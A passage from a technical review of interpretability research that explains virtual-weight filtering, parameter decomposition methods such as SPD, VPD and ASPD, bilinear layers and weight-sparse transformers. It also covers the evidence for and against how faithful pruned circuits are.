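Turner and colleagues measured two things about a weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Take a weight w from a source with activation s to the score of some token, and let p be the probability that the model gives that token. Removing the weight lowers the token's score by sw and leaves the other scores alone. For small changes, the effect on the probabilities is half the variance of a quantity that equals sw with probability p and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the data,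 this is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

A large weight to a token therefore has almost no effect if that token is never plausible when the source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.2 has about 58,000 times the effect of a weight of 5 to a token with probability one in a million.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when somebody removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is the average of

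log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if the token really comes next, otherwise 0)

If sw is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the weight takes probability away from this token and gives it to the others. The second term is the loss this adds when the token was correct. With sw = 3 and p = 0.01, the weight reduces the average loss if the token comes next more than about once in 300 times.

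### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term of this weight's helpfulness is therefore always zero, and the weight can only do harm. It does very little harm because other contributions keep "utions" improbable. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

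This is the clearest evidence that interference weights occur in trained language models. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a bad transcoder or a wrong label can't explain the weight. Nothing in training favored a large weight here, but training couldn't set this weight separately from the others, because all 21 million direct weights pass through the same 256 dimensions.

Large weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder unit responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights are to the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights are to tokens in the Latin alphabet. These large weights were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changed the list. By contrast, the largest weights of a unit for word endings in French and other European languages were misleading, because they were to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by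 effectiveness moved those down the list, but harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

A large weight can also have no function because another input cancels its effect, as in a unit that responds to line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code. The unit's largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through attention, with the opposite sign. The two inputs add up to roughly a constant, so these weights don't make the unit track position. The direct weights that matter are a weak positive one from the line-break token and strong negative ones from other kinds of white space. Attention supplies the information that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the unit from responding to spaces.

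### How much can a filter remove?

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Removed | Weights left | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 | 7% |

This works far better than removing the smallest weights first. But with only 1% of the weights left, about as many as the original model has, the predictions were much worse.

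A better measure might allow more pruning, so the researchers estimated how many weights help at all. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average over a billion tokens, and about 13% had no effect. This would mean about 158 million helpful weights in a single-layer model. Most of the effects are tiny and spread almost evenly around zero, so close to half would be positive even if few of them mattered. But tens of percent of the weights were still helpful when the researchers counted only effects they could distinguish from zero.

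The benefit is much more concentrated than the count suggests. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% for 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. Nobody has tested a model pruned this way, because measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. The estimate also treats each weight separately, and removing millions at once could have quite different effects.

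They conclude that filtering won't produce a model simple enough to read, and that researchers need a better basis, meaning a different set of units for the weights to connect. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can come before any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting these tokens directly takes a million weights, and a filter should keep them all because they all help. Adding one unit that represents "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000 weights, one for each token.

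The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that a better basis exists. Some of the difficulty may come from this model and its transcoder. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and some of the transcoder's units respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues suggest using their measurements to recognise a better basis, in which the great majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful and the few others would be worth reading. Some researchers instead train networks to have few connections, and others split the parameters into components. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between parameter components, because these also interact through the residual stream.

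## Can a network's parameters be split into separate mechanisms?

Writing out every virtual weight of a network produces far more numbers than the network started with. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into a sum of parameter components, each meant to carry one mechanism. Training shapes the components so that the network works just as well on any one input with only a few of them. Its developers wanted an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which they think tend to find features of the data rather than of the model.

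### Three components in two dimensions

Take again the features "French", "recipe" and "Java", with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in a two-dimensional residual stream. Suppose the next layer has three ReLU neurons, one for each feature. The matrix of weights into them is

W = [1 0; −0.5 0.87; −0.5 −0.87]

You can split W by rows, which gives one component per feature. The component for "French" is [1 0; 0 0; 0 0]. On French news the stream is (1, 0), so the pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. If you remove the components for "recipe" and "Java", those two pre-activations become 0 and the output is the same. Removing only one of them, or half of one, also leaves the output unchanged.

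You can also split W by columns, into [1 0; −0.5 0; −0.5 0] and [0 0; 0 0.87; 0 −0.87], which again add up to W. French news needs only the first column, but a recipe needs both. Without the first column, the "recipe" neuron outputs 0.75 instead of 1, and without the second it outputs 0.25. So although there are fewer columns than rows, the columns are a worse candidate for the network's mechanisms.

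All five of these pieces have rank one, which means that each is a column vector u multiplied by a row vector vᵀ. The general form of the decomposition is

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

where c runs over the components. A component measures how much of the direction v_c its input contains and writes u_c in proportion. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, and W has rank two. A method limited to two pieces could never find the three rows. Layers that work on features in superposition have more jobs than dimensions, so researchers allow more components than the rank.

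Infinitely many other sets of pieces add up to W, so adding up to W is very little evidence that a set's pieces are mechanisms. Choosing between the sets depends on which pieces the network needs for which inputs.

### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each component had as many parameters as the whole network. For every input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, ran the network with only the k most important ones, and adjusted the components so that the output matched the original network's. It also trained the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

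Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe three problems with APD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It needs a lot of memory, since splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers. The user has to choose k in advance, and even in toy models APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients also often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

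Their replacement, SPD, uses rank-one components, so a component of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The developers call these pieces subcomponents because a full mechanism may need several of them across different matrices, but this section uses "component" for both.

SPD also does away with k and the gradient estimates. A small auxiliary network learns to predict each component's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1, for each input. SPD then multiplies the component by

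m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can end up at any strength between nothing and full. Training penalises high values of g, and it also penalises any change in the network's output. So g should stay high only for components that the network can't do without.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model used to test APD, and in two harder ones where APD had failed in practice. This is a necessary check, but toy models have far tidier mechanisms than we should expect in a language model. Later in 2025, researchers used SPD to identify the induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task, and also applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. But according to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody had yet checked whether such decompositions survive ablations chosen to break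 them.

In the same year, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey tried a method without ablation, called local loss landscape decomposition. It looks for directions in parameter space such that a few of them account for the gradient on any one input. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the weights, so the method is less informative about what happens when a component is removed entirely.

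### Why remove components adversarially?

Suppose that on some input a network can do without 1,000 of its components, because 500 of them each raise the score of the right answer by 0.1 and the other 500 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 1,000 leaves the score unchanged. Scaling each by a random amount between 0 and 1 typically changes the score by about 0.9, because most of the effects still cancel. But removing only the 500 that lower the score raises it by 50.

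A random test will almost never find that last combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) presents VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which searches for it. During training, gradient ascent adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unneeded components to change the output as much as possible, and the components and their importance values then have to adapt. VPD also keeps SPD's random test.

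The test is this severe because a decomposition could pass a weaker one without reflecting how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each training example gets its own component, chosen to produce the right output for that example by itself and marked as unimportant for all the others. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. Each example then gets exactly the right output from a single component, but the components are a lookup table and have nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition fails once the other components can be present in any combination, because they interfere with the output.

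The same requirement allows explanations to be combined. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second input, the two sets together should still produce both outputs. Without this property, a researcher could explain the network's outputs on a million sentences and still not have explained the network as a whole.

The test can also be too strict. Components that read and write overlapping directions always interfere a little, and a thorough enough search can combine many harmless bits of interference into a large error. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that complete robustness isn't desirable, but they don't know how much is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that somebody might want to perform in practice.

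### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and applied VPD to its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. Of the 38,912 components available, VPD used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token position.

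The 10,000 components contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices. The original matrices contain about 28 million weights, so the decomposition doesn't compress them much. Its advantage is that a reader can ignore 98% of it on any given token.

Doing so considerably increases the loss on new text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

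| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components don't add up to the weights exactly, and these figures exclude the small remainder. When the model uses only the components needed for each token, about 205, its perplexity is about 26% higher than the original model's, but its text still looks much like the original's.

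The adversarial results are weaker, because some combinations of "unimportant" components matter a great deal. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 (it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical). It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and to 40 after 320, at which point the output was useless.

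When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under each of three ways of counting units. But the comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains its components to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer's activations. When both methods had the same objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, though VPD did better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

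To test whether VPD components make sense to a reader, the researchers showed a language model several passages that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD components as with ordinary transcoder units, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. This cutoff seems fair because dropping the components below it hardly changes the loss.

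VPD and transcoders differ more clearly in feature splitting. Larger transcoders tend to break a broad unit into narrower ones, so the list of features depends on how many units the researchers allow. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original capacity. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 components every time (counting only those active at least once in a million tokens), while transcoders used nearly all their available units. If VPD split a component into specialised copies and marked only one as needed on each input, the adversarial search would switch on the others and make the output too large. The steady count doesn't prove that the runs found the same components, but the number used barely depended on the capacity the researchers chose.

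### Attention spread across heads

Each of this model's attention layers has six heads, and researchers usually treat the head as the unit of explanation. A VPD component of the query or key matrix can extend over all six. For one head, the attention score between positions i and j, at a distance Δ, becomes

Σ (xᵢ · v_c)(u_cᵀ R(Δ) u_d)(v_d · xⱼ)

Here c runs over the query components and d over the key components, and R(Δ) is the RoPE rotation for distance Δ. The vectors u_c and u_d are the parts of the components that belong to this head. The middle factor depends only on the weights, so we can calculate which pairs of components favour which distances without running the model. Its sign is arbitrary, as it was for the pairs of directions in CLIP's heads, so Bushnaq and colleagues use data to settle it, checking whether x · v is usually positive or negative on tokens where the component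 is important.

In the second layer, 15 query components and 48 key components are in use, giving 720 pairs. One pair interacts strongly at short distances in several heads. Both of its components are important on more than 96% of tokens, so the pair looks like a general mechanism for attending to the recent past. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it, while removing other query components had no visible effect. Someone analysing the heads one at a time would have labelled one of them a "previous token head", but it puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and the mechanism also operates in neighbouring heads.

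Other pairs are more selective. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It interacts with a key component that responds to "it" and another that responds mostly to "there", and it has no effect without one of them. The mechanism is rather crude, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

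### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components responsible using both adversarial ablation and the more common method of searching for a small set of components that gives the right answer when all the others are removed.

The usual method found six components that suggest a simple explanation. Components in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the princess is female to the next position. Components in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could come next. With only these six components, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. It also rises when the other components are present at random strengths, but adversarially chosen strengths reduce it to below 0.0005.

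The search with adversarial ablation kept 150 components, including nearly all of the six. Choosing the other components' strengths adversarially reduces the probability only to 0.443. For "The prince lost", a similar search kept 160 components, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the graph for the princess. The usual method keeps six components for this sentence too. When run on the princess sentence with those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts male pronouns by default.

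Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six-component circuit isn't a faithful account of the prediction, and that much published work on circuits probably has the same fault. The adversarial result alone doesn't establish this, since the search may be exploiting interference. A second example is more convincing. After "< u , v", the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing the second layer's attention outputs at the last position cuts this to 0.015. Yet when the researchers removed the same outputs from a circuit that left out everything they had marked as unimportant, the probability stayed close to 1. Judged by the usual test, an essential part of the model would have seemed unnecessary. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small had a related problem when it outperformed the full model on sentences with two Marys.

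The larger graphs are more faithful but much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 components.

### Changing one component by hand

If a component implements a mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a component in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on colons in general, and tried to change it so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

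The edit kept the reading direction v and replaced the writing direction u with −αw, where w is the output direction for "o" and α sets the strength. Because v · x is negative on emoticons, the minus sign makes the component add a positive amount of w. The edit required no training, raised the probability of "o" after the start of an emoticon, and had limited effects elsewhere.

They compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small correction to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. So the manual edit is mainly useful as evidence about the component, or when examples are scarce. The researchers acknowledge that they picked emoticons because a few of the model's components seemed to handle only emoticons.

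They also list more general limitations. Their graphs show how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt, but the output can't be calculated from the graph alone. That would require an account of how components interact inside the nonlinearities, which they have only begun to study. They have no general measure of how simple a component is. Rank is a poor substitute, because a rank-one component can serve one purpose when v · x is strongly positive and an unrelated one when it is strongly negative. They penalise components that are often active to try to separate such cases. Their procedure for grouping components across matrices is largely untuned, and it misses mechanisms that work at several token positions at once. Finally, they have examined only a few behaviours of one small model.

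### Tying components to features

All the favourable results for VPD come from its developers. An outside test appeared in September 2026, but it was by researchers promoting a competing method. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition describes what the model does. The small matrix W, for example, can be split by rows or by columns. Cao et al. propose using the model's activations to choose between decompositions.

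Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse set of activation features, much like a sparse autoencoder's, and pairs each feature with one rank-one component. The component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. If g_c is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the matrix's output is approximately

Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Training makes this sum match the matrix's real output and makes the features reproduce the residual stream. Because the outputs are compared at the matrix, the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers, which makes large models easier to handle.

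Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and used the same odd-one-out test, in which guessing gives 20%:

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder variant | VPD | VPD, importance above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 68% | 54% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 62% | 29% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 57% | 60% | 22% | 26% |

VPD performs close to chance in the two larger models. This may mean that it doesn't scale, or that it needs more careful tuning than a competitor had reason to give it. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting VPD's sparsity and adding their own training signal, but neither fixed the problem. They also used VPD on single matrices, while its developers decomposed a whole model at once.

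Researchers removed the components of Qwen-3-8B that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the total change fell on that feature. Removing ASPD's components was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, while removing VPD's was no better than random. Even with ASPD, though, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature.

GPT-2 small is the only model the researchers decomposed completely, into 442,368 components. They used these components to study the circuit that identifies indirect objects. Removing one query component and one key component from an S-inhibition head largely stopped it from attending to the second "John", which is good evidence that these two implement the mechanism. Some of the other components were too general. The induction head had one for "a word that follows a name" but none for "a word that follows John", and the name mover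 had none specific to "Mary". The researchers already knew from earlier work which heads to examine, so this doesn't show that the method would have found the circuit unaided.

Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights, or the unneeded ones to be removable in every combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements after finding that these made a transcoder-based version of their method worse and had mixed effects on VPD. They still think the second may be valuable because it prevents feature splitting. Without either requirement, ASPD is in some ways closer to a transcoder than to a decomposition of the weights, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula.

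Activation features narrow the choice of decomposition but may not make it unique. If ASPD's features depend on the random starting point as much as sparse autoencoder features do, the components attached to them will too.

### Does this count as reading the weights?

VPD's components and the small remainder add up to the model's actual weights. Any selection of the components also gives a set of weights for the same architecture, so a researcher can run it on any input, including one unlike anything in the training text. This keeps VPD much closer to the original weights than a transcoder, which replaces the MLP layer with a different, wider network. Once VPD has found the components, researchers can answer some questions about them by multiplication alone.

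Parameter decomposition relies on data as well as weights. VPD finds the components by running the model on a large amount of text, and different text could produce a different decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a narrow set of texts to obtain only the components relevant to it. The importance values come from a separate transformer that takes the model's activations at every layer as input, and nobody has explained how it computes them. The unneeded components aren't entirely harmless when left in place, so this transformer may help produce the right output through its choice of which components to switch off.

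The hardest mechanisms to separate are those that the data never exercises. For example, if the two inputs of the toy network with output y = h₁ − 2h₂ are never on together in the data, h₂ is always zero. VPD could keep the output weights [1 −2] as a single component that is important whenever an input is on, or split them into [1 0] and [0 −2], where the second is never important. Both versions give the right output on all the data and need the same number of important components for each input, so training favours neither.

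In the single-component version, a researcher would look at the examples and label the component "an input is on, so raise the output". The label is wrong when both inputs are on, but no example shows the mistake. In the split version, [0 −2] would look unused and safe to ignore. Both versions still contain the −2, so someone who inspected the numbers could find it, but the decomposition gives them no reason to look. ASPD might lose the −2 entirely, because its components only have to reproduce the matrix's output on the data, and [1 0] does that perfectly.

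## Can networks be trained so that their weights are readable?

With parameter decomposition, researchers try to split a trained network's weights into parts they can understand. The alternative is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. Researchers have tried doing this by removing the nonlinearity, whose effect depends on the inputs, and by removing most of the connections.

### Layers that multiply

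A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of its input. The layer computes

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Another matrix then turns the products into the layer's output. A single neuron with weights w and v computes

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of such neurons, so it also has the form xᵀMx for some matrix M. Since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, you can replace each entry of M and its mirror image across the diagonal with their average without changing the output. This gives a symmetric matrix Q, and the output is the quadratic form xᵀQx.

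A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ, which we can give length 1. In terms of these,

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern. The layer measures how much of the pattern the input contains, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. It then adds these terms together, so a reader can study one pattern at a time.

Take a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which outputs x₁x₂. Here wvᵀ = [0 1; 0 0], so Q = [0 0.5; 0.5 0]. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 on the direction (1, 1)/√2 and −1/2 on the direction (1, −1)/√2, which gives

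x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

| x₁ | x₂ | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two terms cancel when only one input is on, and only the first remains when both are on. A layer that checks whether two things are present together should therefore have a pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign.

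The toy network has an even simpler task, which is to output 1 when exactly one input is on. A bilinear neuron with w = v = (1, −1) computes (x₁ − x₂)², which is correct for inputs of 0 and 1. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. For inputs other than 0 and 1, it differs from the ReLU version. For example, when x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, the bilinear neuron outputs 9 and the ReLU version outputs −1.

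Q also removes much of the arbitrariness in the weights. Doubling w and halving v leaves Q unchanged, and so does swapping them. Computing x₁x₂ with two neurons, one for each term of the sum above, also gives the same Q. Any two different symmetric matrices give different outputs on some input, so the layer's function determines Q completely. The eigenvectors are fixed up to sign, except where several eigenvalues are equal.

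### Digits and clothes

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. For each digit, they calculated the Q that produces its score and drew its eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors lower the score for a 5, for example by responding to an upward curve in the top right. In the clothing network, the main eigenvectors detect edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

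Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. When Pearce and colleagues retrained the network from other starting points, the strongest eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 with the earlier ones. They were much more consistent across training runs than the features of the sparse autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose compared, though recognizing digits is far easier than modeling language.

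They also tried a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to classify images by whether they resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Other researchers had already solved the challenge for its original network, but they needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture. One eigenvector is enough for both the picture and its negative because their dot products with it have opposite signs, and squaring makes them equal. But the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so the result applies only to the bilinear one.

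### Directions that the inputs never use

A large eigenvalue matters only if inputs lie along its eigenvector. On average, an eigenvector contributes λᵢ times the mean of (qᵢ · x)² over the data. An eigenvalue of 10 contributes 0.01 if that mean is 0.001, while an eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes 1 if the mean is 2. In the x₁x₂ example, if the two inputs are always equal, which Q does not show, the second term is always zero and the layer just squares their shared value.

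The unused directions can still be a weakness. Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to make adversarial masks, patterns that cause a network to misread a digit when added to the image. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one directly would be imprecise. Instead, they took ten strong eigenvectors and calculated a mask whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. A mask for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3, but it made the network misread many images as 3s and lowered accuracy far more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled. Constructing the mask took no training and no runs of the network.

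The most interesting masks come from a network trained without added noise. Its eigenvectors put weight on odd pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues confined a mask to edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images, and it still worked. Tests on ordinary digits would rarely activate these pixels and so could miss the weakness, but it is visible in the weights. The researchers did need the data to know which pixels are rarely active.

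### Negation in a small language model

For the middle layers of a language model, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features instead of the ten digit scores, so this part of their analysis depends on data. They trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories and picked out a feature in its fourth layer that activates on words like "not" and "never" and promotes words like "good" and "safe".

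The Q for this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the pair for x₁x₂. One group of input features promotes negative words such as "bad", and another marks negation. Features from either group alone activate both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When features from both groups are present, they mainly activate the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. The layer therefore turns "not" plus a prediction of "bad" into a prediction of "good".

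The two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation rises to 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active, but even there the eigenvectors account for only a little over half of the variation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. In a broader check on three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, again only on inputs where the feature is active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although measures of the autoencoder's quality hardly changed.

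Bilinear layers don't make a whole transformer this easy to read, because softmax and normalisation remain and the layers are stacked. Each bilinear layer is quadratic in its input, so two in a row involve fourth powers and six involve 64th powers. Pearce and colleagues therefore read one layer at a time. They also warn that eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, while the network's real patterns may not be, and that a single eigenvector may respond to several unrelated things.

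Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. With the same amount of data, a small language model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. The researchers also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually making its SiLU activation linear during further training. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and no conversion, which makes perplexity about 5% worse. They did not read the converted model's weights.

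### Setting almost every weight to zero

Removing connections has much greater drawbacks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI to write Python code while keeping most of their weights at exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In most places in the model, they also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be non-zero.

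Sparsity gives meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but in a sparse one it would mix the coordinates and fill in the zeros in the weights. A neuron that reads from only a few coordinates also can't easily spread one concept over hundreds of them.

Another reason, which Gao gives in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that sparse weights leave no interference weights. This is a little too strong, because a weight can remain non-zero without doing anything useful. In a different sparse model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron with 86 non-zero input weights. For 66 of them, removing that weight alone had no measurable effect.

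To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that selects which neurons, attention channels and stream coordinates to keep. They froze everything else at its average activation and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly hurt performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

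The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as its value, so it copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing lists is a better test of understanding because it led to predictions. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a list nested inside another with two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model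 did close long nested lists with too few brackets. They could also make it close a flat list with too many by putting an extra open bracket in a comment beforehand.

The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Even for these circuits, the connections alone would not always have been enough to work out what a circuit does. The string circuit's main components have 41 connections, few enough that someone might work out what they do without choosing a task first. The main parts of the list circuit have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

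Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

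### When the pruned circuit isn't the model's

The circuits come from a search for a small set of parts that does the task, and such a search may find a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with two-layer models he trained on simple stories. He first repeated the main comparison and found that sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of his three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

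He then ran the search on a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The model had no reason to learn this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough that a researcher could mistake it for a real finding.

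Another circuit for "she" and "he" did not show that, in the full model, a head at the end of the phrase attends strongly to the name. The circuit contained none of the parts that compute this attention pattern, so the head attended to all the words equally. The circuit still worked because the only values it kept responded to names and hardly anything else, so averaging over the phrase picked up the name anyway.

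Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node's activation distinguished questions from statements in the circuit for questions, but not in the full model. Comparing a node's activations before and after pruning is one way to test for this, and it needs no new prompts.

Drori's last test used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, where a model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that were almost always wrong on them. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small had a similar problem, so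 the problem isn't confined to sparse models.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. So we can't tell from his results how often the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong. Normalisation also helped his small circuits, since it amplifies the signal left after most nodes are removed. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger, and they then generalised better in one model and worse in another.

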